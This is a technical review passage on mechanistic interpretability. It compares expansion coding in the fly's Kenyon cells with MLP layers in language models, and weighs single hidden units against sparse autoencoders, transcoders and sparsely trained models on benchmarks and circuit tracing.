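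In the toy model, overlap between unrelated features is a drawback of fitting more features into the same space, whereas in the fly, as Parnas and colleagues explain, overlap between Kenyon cell patterns carries information about how similar two odours are. One output neuron responds to new odours but not familiar ones, and its response to a new odour is weaker if that odour resembles a familiar one. A code with one cell per odour would have no such overlap and could represent only 2,000 odours. The fly would also miss an odour whenever its one cell failed to respond.

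A fixed list of features may be an idealisation for language models as well. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property that would get its own neuron in a large enough network. They tentatively prefer the third. If language models have no fixed list of features, it might be better to judge an MLP layer by what a readout can learn from it, as theorists do with Kenyon cell codes, than by how many features it represents.

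An MLP layer may also have too few hidden units to give each feature its own. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Suppose a 768-dimensional residual stream carried 50,000 features. Giving each feature its own unit would require an expansion ratio of 65. A fourfold layer has enough units for only 6% of the features, so most would have to stay packed or share units. Different layers could unpack different features, but T5's 12 encoder layers have 36,864 hidden units in total, which is still too few.

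The word "superposition" itself can mislead, because Bricken and colleagues use it for something else in sparse distributed memory.

| | Feature superposition | Superposition in SDM |
|---|---|---|
| What adds up | Directions of the features present in the current input | Values of items written in the past |
| Where the sum is | An activation vector | One unit's storage vector |
| When interference occurs | When the features present have overlapping directions | Whenever a query activates a unit that also stores other items |
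| What keeps errors small | Features rarely occur together, and a nonlinearity removes small errors | Many units contribute, and the nearest item appears in more of them |

A feature adds to an activation vector only when it is present, so rare features seldom interfere with others. An item stored in an SDM unit, however, stays in the unit's sum permanently, even if it is rarely retrieved. An MLP could have both kinds of superposition, with many training examples summed in its weights and many features summed in its activations, but evidence for one kind is not evidence for the other.

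### Computing with more features than units

A layer with fourfold expansion might not need a separate unit for each feature, because it could compute useful functions of many features that share units. Researchers call this computation in superposition. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied a layer that must compute the logical AND of every pair of features. The obvious method uses one unit per pair, since ReLU(A + B − 1) is 1 only when A and B are both present. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 units.

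Hänni and colleagues instead connect each unit to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1, so a unit becomes active when at least two of its features are present. To read off a particular pair, one averages the units connected to both. Suppose that 3,072 units each connect to any given feature with a probability of 10%. About 31 units connect to both A and B, and their average output depends on which features are present:

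- If only A and B are present, it is 1.
- If only A and some other feature are present, it is about 0.1, because one in ten of these units also connects to the other feature.
- If two features other than A and B are present, it is about 0.01.

A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the right answer for a typical pair, and 3,072 units cover all 499,500 pairs. The method fails when too many features are present. If A occurs with nine other features but not B, the average is about 0.9, almost the same as when B is present.

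The layer is sparse as a by-product. When two features are present, about 1% of its units activate. With three features it is 2.8%, and with five it is 8%. The 2.8% is close to T5's 2.7% only by coincidence, because the 10% chance of connection is an arbitrary choice. Each unit is connected to about 100 features, which makes it very polysemantic. It also looks much like a Kenyon cell, with random positive inputs and a threshold that needs more than one of them at once.

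The inputs in this example arrive on separate lines. If they were also in superposition, as they would be in a residual stream, the width would have to grow roughly with the square root of the number of features. Hänni and colleagues also prove that the ANDs can be read out with small error from a sufficiently wide layer of random weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a related result in a toy model of the same task, where training with a frozen random first layer led to a similar pattern of readouts. Random expansion can therefore make available combinations that nothing downstream uses, so finding a feature with a readout doesn't show that the network relies on it.

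These theorems concern very large networks. The width that guarantees a small error for every pair grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features this factor alone is about 25 billion. The theorems also assume that each feature is either on or off and that only a few are present at once.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives an upper limit on how many features a network can compute. If a network can be set up to compute any list of M pairwise ANDs, its weights must encode which list it computes. A list has at least M! possible orderings, so this takes about M log₂ M bits. A network with n units per layer, a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. It can store far more, since the number of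 nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper also constructs a network that comes close to the n²/log n limit without errors when at most two features are present.

For a layer of 4d units, the same counting argument gives a rough ceiling. T5-Base's keys and values have 2 × 3,072 × 768, or about 4.7 million, weights. If each weight stored 8 bits, they would hold about 38 million bits, enough to specify about 1.8 million features at 21 bits each, or nearly 600 per hidden unit. A real layer probably computes far fewer, but the fourfold expansion doesn't by itself rule out computing many more features than units. The ceiling depends on the number of weights, so doubling only the hidden layer roughly doubles it, while doubling the residual stream as well roughly quadruples it.

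The ceiling does not apply to every function. Hänni and colleagues' layer can exceed it because computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode which task was chosen. Shi and colleagues stress that Adler and Shavit's bound covers a network that must be able to take on any task in a family, and that one specialised function may need much less.

Whether training finds such solutions depends on the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 ReLU units to compute the ReLU of 100 features, each present on 2% of inputs. With the usual squared error, the network computed half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. It handled all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more. An earlier network of this kind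 had seemed to do the same under squared error, but Shi and colleagues describe later work that traced its advantage to an unintended extra term in the task.

In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature strongly activated 5 to 7 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.6 units on average, so the code has low overlap even though its units are polysemantic. To test whether the set of active units identified the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's units. The network's largest output switched to the second feature for every pair they tested. When they built codes by hand, reducing the overlap between sets lowered the best code's loss from 1.67 to 1.12 times the trained network's. Language models minimise cross-entropy, not either of these losses, so the experiment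 leaves open whether their training favours sharing units or ignoring the rarer features.

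## Tests on language models: single neurons against learned dictionaries

If a hidden layer unpacks the features that the residual stream holds in superposition, its units should be about as easy to interpret as the features that researchers extract with tools made for that purpose. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide layer that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. From an activation vector x, it computes

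f = g(Ex + b)

x′ = Df + c

where E and D are weight matrices, b and c are bias terms, and g is a function such as ReLU that sets most entries of f to zero. Training brings x′ close to x while keeping few entries of f active. Researchers treat each entry of f as a candidate feature and the matching column of D as its direction. A transcoder has the same form but learns to produce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it acts as a wider, sparser substitute for the layer itself.

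### The early case against single units

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units. The SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight per hidden unit, including some for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the hidden units, without knowing which were which.

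In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested how few units are enough to detect a given property of a text. In early layers, the models they tested represented features such as common two-word phrases with combinations of polysemantic units. Some units in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single property, such as a passage being in French. Early layers can have dedicated units too, since nearly all the units for famous names that Yona and colleagues found were in the first six layers.

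Later studies mostly used SAEs and transcoders to trace circuits, the parts of a model that together produce a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that recent work on circuits has not used hidden units as a baseline. Without that baseline, nobody could tell how much the SAEs were adding.

### Benchmark scores for hidden units

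In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared single hidden units with learned dictionaries on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. They treated each hidden unit as if it were an SAE feature, with its value vector as the direction. The results here are for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 9,216 hidden units per layer. The SAE and the transcoder each had 16,384 features.

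| | Sparse probing (higher is better) | Prediction from a description (higher is better) | Absorption (lower is better) | Output variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.087 | 70% |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.025 | 64% |
| All hidden units | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Ten largest activations only | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.000 | 16% |
| Randomly initialised transformer | 0.798 | 0.679 | 0.007 | 100% (of its own output) |

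Sparse probing picks the few units whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a property, such as positive sentiment. It then trains a classifier on those units alone and measures its accuracy on new texts. The hidden units scored only 0.019 below the SAE, and in Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.003. The margins of error were much larger, around 0.1 to 0.16, but they mainly reflect differences between tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might still show that a small gap is real.

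The transformer with random weights scored 0.798, so even the SAE scored less than 0.05 higher than an untrained network. Expansion coding is one possible explanation, because a wide random layer keeps different inputs distinct and the words in a text reveal a lot about its subject. Ye and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may be picking up unintended signals in the datasets.

The SAE had a clearer lead over the hidden units in how well its features could be described. GPT-4o wrote a short description of each unit or feature from examples of its activity, then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Most of the gap disappeared when Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest activations for each token. Hidden units therefore seem hard to describe largely because of their many weaker activations, which a description based on the strongest examples tends to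 miss.

Hidden units did better on absorption, which occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate on New York because New York has its own feature. The test measures absorption in features for the first letter of a word, and the hidden units showed almost none.

The remaining tests were less informative. The SAE scored higher than the hidden units (0.170 against 0.041) at separating properties that usually occur together, such as gender and profession, but Ye and colleagues warn that these scores can range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many features are removed. Another test measures whether one fact about something, such as a country's capital, can be changed without changing others, such as its continent. The other facts stayed the same at least 95% of the time, but the intended change succeeded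 only about 1% of the time with hidden units and 0.2% with the SAE.

Ye and colleagues also had one author examine 50 randomly chosen features from each source without knowing where they came from. The author read the ten texts that activated each feature most.

| | Surface pattern, such as one word | Broader concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Hidden units, ten largest activations | 9 | 9 | 32 |
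| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

About 70% of hidden units and about 70% of SAE features had no clear pattern. Noticeably more of the transcoder's features had one, mostly because it had more features for surface patterns. Geva and colleagues' annotators found a pattern in every unit they examined, but they accepted any pattern that occurred in three of 25 examples.

### How much the largest activations carry

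In Gemma-2-2B, keeping only ten hidden units, about 0.1% of the layer, explained 16% of the variance in the layer's output. In Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 24%. Across seven Pythia models, with hidden layers of 2,048 to 20,480 units, it ranged from 4.7% to 27.7% without a steady trend. These layers evidently don't produce their output by looking up only a few values.

But ten units are a much smaller share of the layer than the share of cells active in brain recordings. The 5–10% of Kenyon cells that respond to an odour would correspond to 460–920 of Gemma's hidden units, and T5-Base's 2.7% to about 250. If 460 units contributed equally and in unrelated directions, ten of them would explain about 2% of the variance. The measured figure is 16%, so the largest activations matter far more than average, though most of the output still comes from the other units.

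When Ye and colleagues raised K to keep more activations, the benchmark score for sparse probing improved, but the descriptions predicted activity less well.

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, tested active shares closer to the biological ones. In GPT-2 models of four sizes and Qwen2.5-0.5B, they measured how well the activity of earlier layers predicts whether a unit in the middle layer is active. They then kept only the top 15% or top 5% of activations in each earlier layer and replaced each of the others with its average value when not firing. The predictions were nearly as accurate as before, even at 5%, which is about 154 units per layer in GPT-2 Small. This result can't be compared directly with the 16%, because it measures what later units respond to rather than the variance of the output. It does suggest that an active fraction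 similar to a Kenyon cell layer's can carry most of the signal between MLPs, whereas ten units per layer leave most of the output unexplained.

A comparison with the SAE's 70% also needs care because the SAE has about 100 active features per token, ten times as many, and its training rewards reconstruction with few features. Gemma was not trained under such a limit, unlike the Top-K version of T5, which needed only 64 active units.

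### Circuits traced through hidden units

Arora and colleagues measured how many hidden units Llama-3.1-8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like…", for example, the next word should be "does", not "do". They ranked units by their estimated influence on this choice, kept the top ones, set all the others to their average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived. They also removed only the top units to check that the preference disappeared.

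Previous comparisons had mostly used the layer's output vector instead of its hidden activations. Switching to the hidden activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on the hidden units one by one, but not on the entries of the output vector.

With the usual method of estimating influence, circuits of hidden units still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers for the given input and computes each unit's contribution from a single backward pass. Gated units need a correction because they multiply two inputs together. If the inputs are 2 and 3, each would get credit for the full output of 6, for a total of 12, so each input's credit is halved. With RelP, about 200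 of the model's roughly 459,000 hidden units reproduced nearly all of its behaviour on the task.

They then traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 units. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" unit made the model answer with the state instead of its capital for most of 50 such questions. An earlier study had found matching groups in a different model, using a form of transcoder. But the 234 units they didn't pick may be harder to explain.

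The result also held for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, though Arora and colleagues describe the hidden units in these models as competitive with SAEs rather than better. Increasing the SAE's width from about 16,000 to 65,000 features did not significantly change circuit size.

SAE circuits do have the advantage of exact zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs with a total of 425,984 features across all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. To find the features that matter, it compared the model's activations on two versions of each prompt. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 features (2.5–7.3%) differed between versions, so the rest could be ignored from the start. The model has fewer hidden units (239,616), but its smooth nonlinearity leaves almost all of them slightly active. However, the SAEs don't reconstruct the activations exactly, so the experiment adds the missing part back to keep the model's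 output unchanged. Some of the computation therefore passes through a term that no feature explains.

Knittel and Pfister looked for sparse dependencies without choosing a task. A hidden unit's input is a sum of contributions from all the earlier units and attention outputs. Each contribution is an activation times the dot product of the contributor's output vector and the unit's key (after normalisation). They ranked the contributions by how much they varied across text, kept the top few per cent, and replaced the rest with their averages. With 5% kept, the approximated input still distinguished active from inactive units well in most layers. When they applied this to every layer at once, the models' predictions barely changed at moderate sparsity, though Qwen2.5-0.5B needed more connections than the smaller GPT-2 models.

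They found this surprising, given how much superposition the residual stream is supposed to contain. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, about 34,000 units lie upstream. If 5% of them were active at strength 1, with value vectors of length 1 in random directions, their dot products with a key of length 1 would each be about 0.036 in size and would add up to about 1.5, more than a single unit pointing exactly along the key would contribute. The test's success suggests that real interference is weaker than this, or that it comes mostly from a limited number of units.

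Part of the effect would appear even without any special wiring. If a key had random dot products with thousands of equally variable contributors, the top 10% would still account for about 44% of the variance, because normally distributed values differ in size. The approximate input would then have a correlation of 0.66 with the true one. Knittel and Pfister compared their selection with random selection of contributors, but a model with random weights would be a more informative comparison. Keeping 10% of the contributors is also much less sparse than a granule cell's wiring. In GPT-2 Small's last layer, it leaves more than 4,000 contributors, whereas a granule cell has about four inputs. If only 5% of those 4,000 were active at once, about 200 would influence the unit.

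### Why the gap might be so small

Hidden units may do well because the hidden layer has less superposition than researchers had assumed. The small circuits support this, but the tasks favour that result. The toy model predicts that frequent, important features get their own dimensions while rare ones share, and subject-verb agreement comes up in almost every English sentence. A fair test of superposition would use features that occur once in a million tokens.

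A small circuit can also consist of polysemantic units. Suppose one unit responds to plural nouns and to the names of chemicals. In a test containing only sentences about parents, athletes and secretaries, it would look like a plural unit, and keeping it would preserve the model's choice of verb. The other 200 or so units could all be like this. Superposition depends on how many tasks each unit serves, and counting the units needed for one task doesn't measure that.

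The benchmarks may also be too weak to show a difference. The high score of a random transformer suggests this, as does the design of the description test. As Ye and colleagues describe it, GPT-4o had to label 14 texts, exactly two of which activated the feature. Labelling all 14 as inactive would be right 12 times, or 86% of the time, which is more accurate than any method in the table. The scores can still rank methods, but a score of 0.78 doesn't mean that the descriptions explain 78% of what the features do.

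Finally, SAEs may produce interpretable features that the model doesn't use. Ye and colleagues cite work in which SAEs found seemingly meaningful features in a randomly initialised transformer. They also compared the directions of their transcoder's features with the value vectors of the hidden units, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For 66% of the transcoder's features, no hidden unit had a similarity above 0.3, and only 3.2% had a match above 0.9. One interpretation is that the transcoder invents features.

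Superposition would produce the same mismatch, though. If a hidden unit served n features with perpendicular directions of equal length, its value vector would be their sum, and its cosine similarity with each would be 1/√n. That is 0.71 for two features and 0.29 for twelve. If a transcoder recovered twelve real features from such a unit, none of them would count as matched. The mismatch alone therefore can't show whether the transcoder invented its features or recovered them. Some of the unmatched transcoder features were clearly meaningful, since the annotator judged 28% of a sample to represent broader concepts.

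Of the three explanations, weak benchmarks have the best direct evidence, because the random transformer provides a baseline. Weak benchmarks also make the other two explanations harder to test, since a benchmark that barely separates trained from random networks can't show whether SAE features or hidden units are closer to the network's true features. Small networks with features known in advance, like those of Elhage and colleagues, would give a clearer answer, but the results may not carry over to language models.

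### Models trained to be sparse

Training a model to be sparse from the start removes the need for a dictionary. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. At that level, a hidden unit reading from a residual stream with 4,000 entries would keep about four input weights, as many as a granule cell has inputs. The researchers also limited activity mildly, to about one activation in four.

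To test whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. The circuit for closing strings had 12 parts and nine connections. One hidden unit detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The model still performed well when everything outside the circuit was removed, but did much worse when only the circuit was removed.

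Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. One model measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists wrongly.

Sparser weights made the models worse at predicting code when the total number of weights, including zeros, stayed the same. Enlarging the models without adding non-zero weights improved both prediction and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider such models too inefficient ever to match the best ordinary ones.

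These models became easier to understand mainly through sparse wiring. Their active fraction was about 25%, higher than that of the Kenyon cell code and most of the trained ReLU layers measured so far. Ordinary MLPs lack sparse wiring, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this matters for what single units represent. However, the weights and activations were both sparse, so their separate effects are harder to judge from the main comparison.

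Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, made the activity sparse instead. His layer computes

y = g₁(k₁·x) v₁ + g₂(k₂·x) v₂ + …

as a gated MLP does, but a separate small network sets the gates g and leaves only eight of them non-zero in each of several parallel channels. To choose among a million units, it scores two lists of 1,000 and combines one entry from each list, so it needs 2,000 scores instead of a million. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the MLP weights were in use for any one token.

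When trained with the same number of arithmetic operations, these models predicted text at least as well as models with ordinary MLPs, gated MLPs or other sparse designs. Adding a nonlinearity to the selected units made predictions worse. ReLU, for example, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 18.2 to 21.1. Selection alone evidently supplies enough nonlinearity. Schug counted operations, not training time, and current hardware handles dense calculations more efficiently.

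To see whether the selected units form meaningful groups, Schug trained a small four-layer model on children's stories. Tokens with similar roles, such as the names of characters, activated similar sets of units. He then replaced the gates for one noun with those for another, which moderately shifted the model's prediction of the following adjective ("The turtle was slow") towards the second noun's adjective. This shows that the choice of units carries some information about facts, but he did not test whether single units are monosemantic. He cites separate work in which units became less polysemantic as their layers became more sparsely active.

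### The SAE as a counterpart of the Kenyon cell layer

An SAE has more in common with an expansion layer than an MLP does in some respects, as these figures for Gemma-2-2B show.

| | MLP layer | SAE on the layer's output | Kenyon cells of a fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2,304 | 2,304 | about 150 |
| Width | 9,216 | 16,384 | about 2,000 |
| Expansion ratio | 4 | 7 | about 13 (37 by glomerulus) |
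| Active per input | nearly all non-zero | about 100 (0.6%) | 100–200 (5–10%) |
| Input weights | trained to predict text | trained to reconstruct activations | largely random |
| Read by | later layers | nothing in the model | 34 output neurons |

The expansion ratio rises to 28 for an SAE with 65,000 features, which is within the range of estimates for the fly. SAEs also have an explicit mechanism for keeping activity low. In a Top-K SAE, features compete for a fixed number of active slots, much as Kenyon cells compete by exciting the APL neuron, which inhibits them in return. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which outputs zero up to a threshold and the full input above it. This makes it closer than a ReLU to a cell that either fires or doesn't. With a threshold of 2, an input of 1.9 gives 0 and an input of 2.1 gives 2.1, whereas a ReLU with a bias of −2 would give 0.1 for the second input.

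The 100 or so active features happen to match the number of active Kenyon cells, but the SAE has many more units. An average SAE feature is active on 0.6% of tokens, while an average Kenyon cell responds to 5–10% of odours, so SAE features are about ten times more selective. This reflects their different purposes. SAEs are trained with the aim that each feature stands for one thing, whereas a fly identifies an odour by the pattern of activity across many cells. Overlap between these patterns is useful to the fly, but researchers usually consider it a fault when SAE features split or absorb one another.

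Training also adjusts an SAE's input weights so that its features can be used to reconstruct the original activations, whereas a Kenyon cell's inputs are largely random, and nothing in the fly has to reconstruct the activity of its projection neurons. An SAE with a frozen random encoder and a trained readout would be a closer model of the mushroom body, though probably a poor tool for finding features.

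An SAE is also not part of the computation it describes, so removing it leaves the language model unchanged, whereas removing a fly's Kenyon cells would cut the path from smell to learned behaviour. Replacing the MLP's output with the SAE's reconstruction loses the 30% of the variance that the SAE doesn't explain. A transcoder is more like a Kenyon cell layer because it takes the MLP's input and could replace the MLP, but Gemma's transcoder explains even less of the output's variance (64%).

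Expansion coding theory suggests a more practical test. If an SAE did for a language model what Kenyon cells do for a fly, a simple classifier should learn more easily from the SAE's features than from the activations the SAE was trained on. Ye and colleagues cite two studies in which SAE features had no clear advantage over the raw activations and sometimes did worse. A likely reason is that the raw activations already have thousands of dimensions, enough for a linear readout to separate many categories. The fly starts with about 50 kinds of odour signal, so it has much more to gain from a wider layer.
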